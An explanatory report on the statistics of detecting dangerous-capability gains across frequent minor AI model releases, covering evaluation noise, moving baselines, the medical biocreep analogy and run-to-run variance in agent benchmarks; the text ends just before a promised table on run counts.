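# Detecting capability changes between minor AI model releases

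## Minor releases and how dangerous capabilities are tested

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. The tests measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer compares the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A full evaluation is the complete set of tests used to decide whether a model needs those safeguards.

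Developers now update their models every few weeks. Many of these updates are minor releases, which the developer presents as revisions of an existing model rather than a new generation. They often get a lighter safety assessment than a new generation would. Several small gains can then add up to take a model past a threshold, even if no single comparison between two releases showed a clear change. Whether the developer notices depends on how precise its tests are and when it repeats the full evaluation.

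### What can change in a minor release

For a minor release, the developer may have trained the AI model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It may also have kept the same weights and changed something around them. Many current models work through a problem before they answer, and the developer can change how much of this reasoning effort they use by default. It can also add tools, such as a web browser or a command line, or rewrite the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act in steps. Any of these changes can let the model solve a task it used to fail.

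*Version Drift*, an essay on how long an evaluation stays valid, points out that the test can change too. If someone patches a scoring script or replaces the AI model that grades the answers, the score changes while the tested model stays the same. The essay also warns against trusting model names, because some are aliases that always point to the newest version, while others are pinned to one dated version. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, whose work the essay discusses, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences in behaviour. As outsiders, they could not tell how much of the difference came from new weights, new safety policies or something else.

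In August 2026, OpenAI put new models into ChatGPT under the names GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July models of the same names. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card in which OpenAI publicly reports its safety tests for the update, distinguishes the two Sol models only by month of release. Paying users also got a slider for reasoning effort, so the model and its settings changed on the same day.

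Version numbers are no better as a measure of change. OpenAI sells its models in several grades. Astra has been the most capable since September 2026, followed by Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as "a next-generation model", so despite its number it was not a minor release by the definition above. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, with both models at medium effort, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. On the same benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI figures that Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came out one week after GPT-6 Sol, yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described it as nearly matching the much more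 expensive GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work.

Two models with the same version number can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. According to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but rated GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. GPT-6.2 Astra is also a borderline case of a minor release. It is numbered as a revision of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI presented it as "our new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

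### The pace of releases

The list below gives OpenAI's main releases from late June to early December 2026, excluding voice and image products. Most dates come from OpenAI's index of releases. Others are the publication dates of system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised life-science model. The last date is the day the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reported the launch in *OpenAI正式推出新模型GPT-6.2 Cyber* (2026).

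- 26 June: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (limited preview)
- 9 July: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna
- 6 August: updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna
- 3 September: GPT-6 Astra
- 22 September: GPT-6 Sol and Luna
- 29 September: GPT-6.1 Sol
- 7 October: updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna
- 26 October: GPT-6.1 Terra
- 30 October: GPT-Rosalind-6
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol
- 2 December: GPT-6.2 Cyber

From 9 July onward, the average gap between releases is about 16 days. The grades run in parallel, so not every entry updates the one before it, but the Sol name alone covers six releases between 9 July and 17 November. Other companies keep a similar pace. In one week of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom noted in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026).

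Outside testers have to work within the same release schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, the day GPT-6.1 Terra came out. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI sent updated candidate versions on 6 November. The group delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release.

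### From a test to a threshold decision

The biology tests in the August system card show how a developer uses test questions to reach a decision. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological threat is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind. It therefore tests whether a model can find out what went wrong in an experiment. One of its four tests at this level consists of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, each with four to ten statements about a laboratory problem. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

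Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test. A weak prompt, a poor scaffold or a refusal to answer makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and tried various prompts and scaffolds. On a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, it also calculated the score if every refusal counted as correct. SecureBio went further with GPT-6.2 Astra and tested several variants, including one without biological safeguards. OpenAI still calls its results "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more. Elsewhere in the same card, it says it used maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". These statements are consistent only if the upper bound refers to the settings OpenAI offers and the lower bound to everything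 a determined user might try.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, but some tests allow more attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five on every task has a pass@1 of 20%. Its pass@4, the share of tasks it solves at least once in four attempts, is 59%, and its pass@16 is 97%. A change in ability can look large on one of these measures and not show up on another. In the August card, OpenAI used pass@1 for a test of breaking into web applications, where it wanted to measure consistency, and pass@4 for a protein-binding test. In its simulated network attacks, it counted one success in 16 trials as a pass.

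OpenAI compares each score with an indicative threshold, usually taken from human experts. SecureBio had given its virology questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as the threshold. Both August models passed this threshold and those on two other tests. They missed the threshold on the fourth, where the best result was Sol's 44.14% against an expert level of 54%. With three of the four thresholds passed, OpenAI continued to treat both models as High in biology, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to a novice.

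Critical is the next level up, at which a model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat. OpenAI has three tests for it and follows the majority of the results. The first two results were below their thresholds, so OpenAI did not run the third test. "Indicative" here means that no single score settles whether a model has reached Critical. People choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide how many a model must cross. The 31% threshold, for example, depends on which virologists took part.

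OpenAI based its decision partly on comparison with an earlier model. It judged the August models to be below Critical in cybersecurity because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July models, which it had already placed below Critical. The baseline for comparison was July's GPT-5.6, the last release to receive a full evaluation. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had rated that release High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement, the same ratings it gave the August models.

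The developer publishes the results in a new system card or in an addendum to an old one. OpenAI covered GPT-6.2 in a new card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An addendum can rely heavily on earlier cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards from several developers and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They also found that two cards may report the same benchmark with different reasoning effort, tasks or scaffolds, which makes the scores hard to compare directly.

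### Standard error, false alarms and power

Saying that a new model is "similar" to its baseline is a statistical claim. Suppose a model would solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a test gives it one attempt at each of 100 such tasks. Its score will usually differ somewhat from 50%, because some sets of tasks suit it better than others and some attempts go better than others. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a true success rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5 percentage points here, so a score of 45% or 55% would not be unusual.

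The standard error matters even for a single score. The better of the two August models scored 82.97% on OpenAI's 60-question test, which has a threshold of 80%. The standard error of one run through 60 questions at that level is about 5 points, so the model exceeded the threshold by less than one standard error. It could easily have scored below 80% on a different set of 60 questions that were equally hard on average.

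Suppose a new release takes a test of the same size. Both scores have some error, and if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7 points. The developer needs a rule for when to call a gain real, such as flagging any gain above 11.6 points. If the new model is no better than the old one, chance alone will produce a gain that large about 5% of the time, which is a conventional false alarm rate.

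The rule raises few false alarms, but its power, the chance that it detects a real change, is low. If the new model's true success rate has risen from 50% to 55%, a gain about as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the rule will flag it only about 17% of the time. It would miss a true gain of 10 points more than half the time. The developer could instead flag every gain above 5 points, which would raise the power for a 5-point gain to 50% but increase the false-alarm rate to 24%. Using more tasks would improve both rates. To detect the 5-point gain 80% of the time at the original false-alarm rate, each model would have to attempt about 1,230 tasks, but the four biology tests for the High level have only between 60 and 350 questions each.

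Two models may therefore differ even when a test finds "no significant difference" between them. Suppose the new model scores 6 points higher in the example. That gain is too small to be statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. A true gain of 12 points would fit the data as well as no change at all. To show that two models are equally capable, a developer has to say in advance how large a gain would matter and then run enough tasks to rule out a gain of that size.

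Developers sometimes treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as evidence that two models perform comparably. In the August card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol performed "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the previous ChatGPT model on most categories of forbidden content. These tests measured behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but the reasoning is the same. In the extremism category, the share of acceptable answers fell from 94.3% to 90.6%, so the share of unacceptable ones rose by almost two thirds. That may well have been noise, but OpenAI gave no standard errors in the table, so readers cannot tell whether the test was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

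## How small gains pass a threshold unnoticed

A developer that misses one small gain has lost little. The trouble starts when it repeats the same weak comparison at every release.

### Ten releases of one point each

Suppose a developer uses an agent evaluation of 500 multi-step tasks that involve using tools, and sets the capability threshold at a score of 60%. The baseline model solves 50% of the tasks on average, and each later minor release raises that true average by one percentage point, so the tenth release reaches the threshold.

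Scores differ from run to run even when the same model repeats the same tasks. In this example the standard deviation, the typical distance of one run from the model's average, is 1.5 points. This is lower than the 2.2 points given by the formula for independent tasks, because many agent tasks have the same result on every run.

At each release, the developer runs the new model and its predecessor once each and subtracts the scores. The difference has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. A one-sided test for gains, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, flags any measured gain above 1.645 × 2.1, or about 3.5 points. If the true gain is one point, the test flags it only about 12% of the time.

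The developer runs both models again for every comparison, so the ten results are independent. The chance that none of them flags a gain as the model improves from 50% to 60% is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%.

In the other 72% of cases the developer sees at least one flag but can't conclude much from that. If the model had not changed, ten tests would still produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The probability of exactly one flag in ten tests is 38% if the model gains a point each time and 32% if it gains nothing, so a single flag is only weak evidence of a gain. The natural response of repeating the flagged comparison would usually make things worse, because the second run would miss a true one-point gain 88% of the time and the developer would then dismiss the first result as noise.

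### A reference that moves with each release

The test can detect a ten-point gain, but it misses this one because each release is compared with a new reference. Every comparison therefore measures only the latest one-point gain. If the developer compared each release with a fresh run of the baseline, using the same tasks and the same 3.5-point limit, it would flag the second release 24% of the time, the fourth 60%, the fifth 76% and the tenth 99.9%. Repeated comparisons with a fixed baseline also produce false alarms. One way to limit these is a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations across releases.

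Small permitted changes add up similarly across a series of updates. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) examines how often an updated model makes a different decision from its predecessor on inputs that the update was not supposed to affect. Guaranteed limits for single updates can be added to give a limit for the whole series, which grows in proportion to the number of updates. If each update may change up to 5% of these decisions, ten updates may change up to 50%. That is a worst case, since a later update can reverse an earlier change. Capability gains are less likely to cancel out, because developers are trying to produce them.

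One compromise is to compare each model with one from several releases earlier. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for when releases are very frequent, as part of a threshold for automated AI research based on the pace of AI progress. In the example, a comparison with the model five releases back would flag the gain 76% of the time. But the reference model still changes with each release. If the model gained only half a point per release, it would never be more than 2.5 points ahead of the model five releases back, and each comparison would flag it only 32% of the time, however much it had gained since its full evaluation.

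### A threshold status inherited from the predecessor

A developer that checked every release's score against the threshold, as well as the difference between releases, would probably notice the crossing within a few releases. The tenth release will score above 60% in about half of all runs, and a twelfth release, with a true score of 62%, will do so in about 91%.

The developer can miss the crossing for much longer if it assumes that a new release is below the threshold because it is similar to the previous one, which was below it. Small differences add up, so the first and tenth releases are nine points apart even though each release is similar to the one before it. The developer may not have a score to check if its lighter assessment leaves out the tests that define the threshold.

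OpenAI's August 2026 decision on cybersecurity followed this reasoning, but its reference was the July models, which had been fully evaluated. The same argument would be weaker for a later release whose reference had itself inherited its status from an earlier model.

Whether a developer re-evaluates a model can depend on whether it considers the release major or minor. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), six of nine AI providers document substantial re-evaluation on major releases, but this does not cover a series of updates that the provider regards as minor. Google DeepMind instead reassesses later versions of a model if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the frequency of evaluation should not depend on noticing jumps in capability, because by the time a jump is noticed,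 it may be too large for the planned safeguards. In the ten-release example, the problem is that each gain is small, so a developer that looks for a material increase over the previous release will usually find none.

### Gains spread over several tests

Developers usually run several tests, and a model can improve on several of them while staying under the limit on each. Suppose a developer has four evaluations like the one above, and a new release scores 3 points higher on all of them. Each gain is below 3.5 points, so a developer that reads the results one at a time sees nothing unusual. But the average of four independent differences has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so an average gain of 3 points would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

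*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many benchmarks on a common scale, warns that individual benchmarks may miss even major differences in capability. An average across benchmarks can also hide a gain on the few tasks that matter most. After one medical update that Usama and Qadir trained, accuracy on non-medical questions rose by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of the answers to those questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

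Small gains on separate tests can also multiply. In the cybersecurity model used by Anterola and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if every phase succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the phases' probabilities. An attack with five phases, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous one has worked, succeeds 3.1% of the time. If the AI model improves by 3 percentage points on each phase, the attack succeeds 4.2% of the time, about a third more often, even though no phase's test has passed its limit.

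Decision rules for thresholds can also hide gains. Under OpenAI's majority rule for Critical in biology, a model that has moved to just below the threshold on all three tests gets the same rating as one far below it.

### Biocreep in medicine

Medical statisticians have known about a version of the moving-reference problem, which they call biocreep, since at least 2003. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is worse than the current one by no more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a small loss if the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. But if drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, the standard of treatment can decline even though every trial succeeds.

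Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials with 500 patients in each group. The first trial compared a placebo with an effective drug. The true rate of the measured event, such as death, was 1.5 times as high on placebo as on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug of random quality with the current standard. The new drug was approved if the data showed with enough confidence that it kept at least half of the standard's effect, and it usually became the next standard if its estimated effect was also larger. For each combination of assumptions, they repeated the series 1,000 times and counted how often an ineffective drug, defined as one with a placebo-to-drug rate ratio of 1.10 or less, was approved.

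Biocreep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well in every trial. Ineffective drugs won approval in at most 6% of the repetitions, and in many settings they never did. When the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, ineffective drugs won approval in up to 16.3% of the repetitions, and in up to 10.2% even when the trials collected five times as much data. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about how well the current standard worked, the figure rose to as much as 48%.

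Minor AI releases most resemble the setting in which new drugs were on average slightly worse than the standard drug at the time. In one such case, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of the repetitions even with the correct analysis, compared with none when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed. They also found that ineffective drugs were approved more easily when the first trial had overestimated its drug. An AI developer has the same problem if its only baseline run happens to score 1.5 points too high, because every later gain over that run will look 1.5 points too small.

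How serious the risk seems depends on what counts as harm. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) counted losing a meaningful part of the benefit as harm, such as when a new antibiotic for pneumonia works less well than the best existing one. By that stricter measure, the risk could be high even when each drug worked equally well in every trial.

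Evidence from real trials is mixed. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected results from 63 trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones, so a general decline was "not imminent". *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) calculated for 174 trials how likely an accepted treatment was to be worse than the standard. The median was 56%, but the calculation assumed that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse. The result therefore shows that the usual margins filter out few inferior treatments, but it does not measure an actual decline.

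Anything that makes the two groups more alike increases the risk of missing a real difference. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports that if 10% of the patients in a trial switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Poor elicitation can have a similar effect in AI evaluations. If a weak scaffold holds back both releases, their scores will be closer than their abilities.

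AI differs from medicine in several ways, some of which make the problem worse. A drug company has to show that its drug is within the margin, so a small, noisy trial usually leads to rejection. A developer that only looks for a significant gain has the opposite incentive, because a small, noisy test usually finds none and the release goes ahead. New drugs can also be better or worse than the old ones, and in the simulations the standard often moved up and down, whereas AI developers deliberately push capability upward.

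An AI developer that has kept the baseline's weights and scaffold can run the baseline again next to the newest release, whereas medical researchers often cannot repeat their original comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo trials, because repeating them may no longer be acceptable. Rerunning the baseline also guards against the changes in test conditions that caused most of the biocreep in the simulations, provided that the developer uses the same version of the test for both models.

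### Jumps and gradual growth

This would matter little if capability grew in large jumps. The table shows how the chance of missing a 10-point rise depends on step size when, as before, the developer compares each release with its predecessor.

| How the 10 points arrive | Chance that each test flags its gain | Chance that no test flags a gain | Chance of at least one false alarm in as many tests if nothing changes |
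|---|---|---|---|
| 1 release of 10 points | 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 releases of 5 points | 76% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 releases of 2 points | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| 10 releases of 1 point | 12% | 28% | 40% |

Researchers disagree about whether models typically gain abilities suddenly or gradually. Some reported in 2022 that abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger, and others replied in 2023 that the scoring method may create part of the effect. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time, so a modest improvement looks like a large one if only complete solutions count. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) still describes the question as open.

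*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for gradual growth. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of the output of 41 models on realistic text-based tasks from their own jobs. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year, on short and long tasks alike, with little sign of abrupt jumps. At that rate, ten releases that each added one point would make up about a year's progress.

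Office work may be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, however. Mertens and colleagues note that as tasks get longer, success falls much more steeply on software tasks than on office work. An advance can then quickly raise the success rate on software tasks of a certain length from near zero to near 100%. Tests of hacking ability probably resemble software tasks more than office work.

Progress can look smooth over many releases. The research non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, steady exponential growth fits the results since 2019 much better than a straight line. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability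 advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a developer releasing a model every 16 days would lengthen the horizon by only about 8% each time.

Then two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend. A later version of Mythos Preview did better still. In 3 of 10 attempts, it solved a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". A developer can catch such a jump with an ordinary test, but only if it runs the test on the later version.

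AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most striking jump. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network, with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. That difference is clear without careful statistics, but GPT-6 Astra was not a minor release, since it brought both a new version number and a new top grade. The count of complete solutions also doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. It cannot show any gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the step closer to a minor release, because both models reached the maximum.

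Jumps and gradual growth can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several growth curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. The fourth showed no acceleration. A developer that relies on large jumps to detect capability changes would have noticed the arrival of reasoning models, but could have missed a threshold crossing during the growth that followed.

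Large jumps past a threshold are easier to detect than small ones, but the model may be far past the threshold by then. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives the chance of detecting the crossing as 1 − exp(−∫<sub>*y\**</sub><sup>*y*</sup> *r*(*u*) d*u*), where *y\** is the threshold, *y* is the model's true level of danger and *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. Suppose the sensitivity is constant and the tests have a 50% chance of detecting a model 5 units past the threshold. The chance would then be 75% at 10 units past it, but only 13% at 1 unit. If the developer has no tests for the range just above the threshold, *r* is zero there, and a model that advances in small steps can go through several releases in that range before any test detects the crossing.

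## How much agent scores vary when the model has not changed

The ten-release example assumed that the score from one run through 500 tasks typically differs from the model's average by 1.5 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this spread for coding agents and found a median of 1.5 points.

### Ten runs of the same agent

The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from open-source software projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass automated tests. Bjarnason and colleagues used three open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym.

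They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). They used the value recommended for the model and zero, at which the model should always choose the most likely token. That made 12 configurations, and ten runs of each produced 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across runs.

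| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

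The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% on R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature. A developer that ran the benchmark once before and once after an update could have reported a 5-point gain even if the update changed nothing.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compares two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. In a single run, one scored 0.054 higher than the other on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the difference was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero. The original difference came from one unusually low score on one task.

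The figure of 1.5 points is a starting value and may not hold for other agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested open-weight models from 2025 on a single benchmark, and neither scaffold shortened the conversation history during long tasks, though many commercial agents do. Ten runs give a standard deviation that is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

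Scores vary more on smaller tests. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times through 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and an irritable simulated user. Of the 32 scenario-user pairs, the agent passed the automated checks in every run on 15, failed in every run on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Podivilov and colleagues nevertheless call the setup stable, because their quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. But the index averages the pass rate with five scores from an AI grader, which smooths out much of the noise. The counts for the 32 points imply that the pass rate alone has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. A dangerous-capability test that counts successes on a few dozen tasks could be about as noisy.

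### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and above temperature 0 the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference between runs can grow, because the probabilities for each new token depend on the text generated so far.

Scores still vary at temperature 0 because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of the additions can change the last digits of a result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. In all six pairs in the table, the spread at temperature 0 is at least as large as at the recommended temperature.

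Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in the first attempt and "Let me check" in the second. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

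Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower a model's score. It cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. A developer that used this setting to make a dangerous-capability test more repeatable could end up with a test that is just as noisy and underestimates the model's ability.

Hardware and time limits can have larger effects than sampling. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks with limits on time and memory. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026) ran each model five times on the benchmark's second version and found that removing these limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. Scores also changed by 5 to 10 points depending on the speed of the server that ran the model, the number of test environments on one machine, and how the agent's commands were grouped.

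*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 and cut a 30-point gap to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The slower scaffold had mostly been running out of time. Under a tight limit, a minor release can likewise gain points just by working faster, and a busy server can lower an unchanged model's score.

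Repeating the test does not correct such errors, because a slow server or a tight limit can affect every attempt in the same direction. Running the old and new models at the same time on the same machines removes some of the difference, but it does not help a slow model that keeps hitting the time limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 addressed that problem by giving every task eight hours, and leading models then rarely or never ran out of time. Its maintainers followed a method from Anthropic's engineering post on infrastructure noise. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that no longer affected the scores.

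Live environments add noise when a task depends on a website, service or software package that someone else controls. A service may be slow during one run and refuse requests during the next. Some changes are permanent. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about 12 of which had problems because something outside the test had changed.

Scores can also depend on who hosts the model. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the AgentLens quality index when Podivilov and colleagues ran it on their own machines, but 60.6 when they reached it through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts. The gap is about seven times the standard deviation of the five repeated runs. Kimi K2.6 came last in their ranking largely because OpenRouter mishandled the format of its tool commands.

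Automated graders also make scores vary. Automated tests of code usually give the same result each time, but many evaluations use an AI model as the judge. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of them. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred the agent built on its own model family, and in 5% each preferred the other agent. Half of the net bias towards a judge's own family came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with, so graders with a precise marking scheme may agree more often.

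### What more runs can reduce

Extra runs reduce only part of the random error in a score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the part that comes from the choice of tasks from the part that comes from repeated attempts. If a model makes *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the variance of its score, the square of the standard error, is

Var(score) = σ<sub>task</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>run</sub>²/(*nk*)

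Here σ<sub>task</sub>² measures how much the model's true success rate differs from task to task, and σ<sub>run</sub>² measures how much its results vary from run to run on the same task. A task with success rate *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to σ<sub>run</sub>². This contribution is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds, and highest at a success rate of 50%.

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. These figures imply that both variances are about 0.11. A single run therefore has a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate of the agent's ability on tasks of this kind. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 1.6 points, but no number of runs can reduce it below 1.5. A single run through 1,000 similar tasks would also have a standard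 error of 1.5 points.

In an extreme case from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 with web search made 64 attempts at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. It answered 77.3% correctly, but even with 3,200 attempts the 95% confidence interval ran from 68.9% to 85.8%, because another 50 questions might have been easier or harder. The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats every attempt as independent, but here it would give an interval of only about 1.5 points on either side, which is far too narrow.

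With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to add tasks than to repeat the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if σ<sub>task</sub>² is five times σ<sub>run</sub>², four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. But tests for dangerous capabilities often have few tasks, and experts have to write new ones. Once a developer has used every task it has, it can only reduce the noise further by making more attempts at each one.

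An agent's score varies with the choice of tasks and between repeated attempts at the same task. To judge how capable a model is at a kind of task, and so whether it has reached a capability threshold, a developer has to count both sources of noise. When the developer compares two releases on the same tasks, much of the noise from the choice of tasks cancels out. Wang found that the noise from repeated attempts is then usually the larger of the two, so extra runs help more in such a comparison than they do for a single score.

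Developers can estimate how much scores vary between runs much more accurately if they keep the result of every attempt. Wang considers a simulated test in which a model attempts each of 100 tasks five times, with a 50% chance of success each time. Estimating the variance from the five total scores gives a typical error about 22 times as large as estimating it from the results on each task. A developer that saves only the totals would need far more runs to get an equally accurate estimate.

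### How many runs a developer needs

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each of two agents needs before a test will probably detect a given difference:

*n*<sub>runs</sub> = 2 × ((*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × σ/Δ)²

Here, σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and Δ is the true difference in points. The two *z* values are 1.96, for a 5% false-alarm rate counting gains and losses together, and 0.84, for 80% power. The table shows the results for the smallest, median and largest measured spreads.

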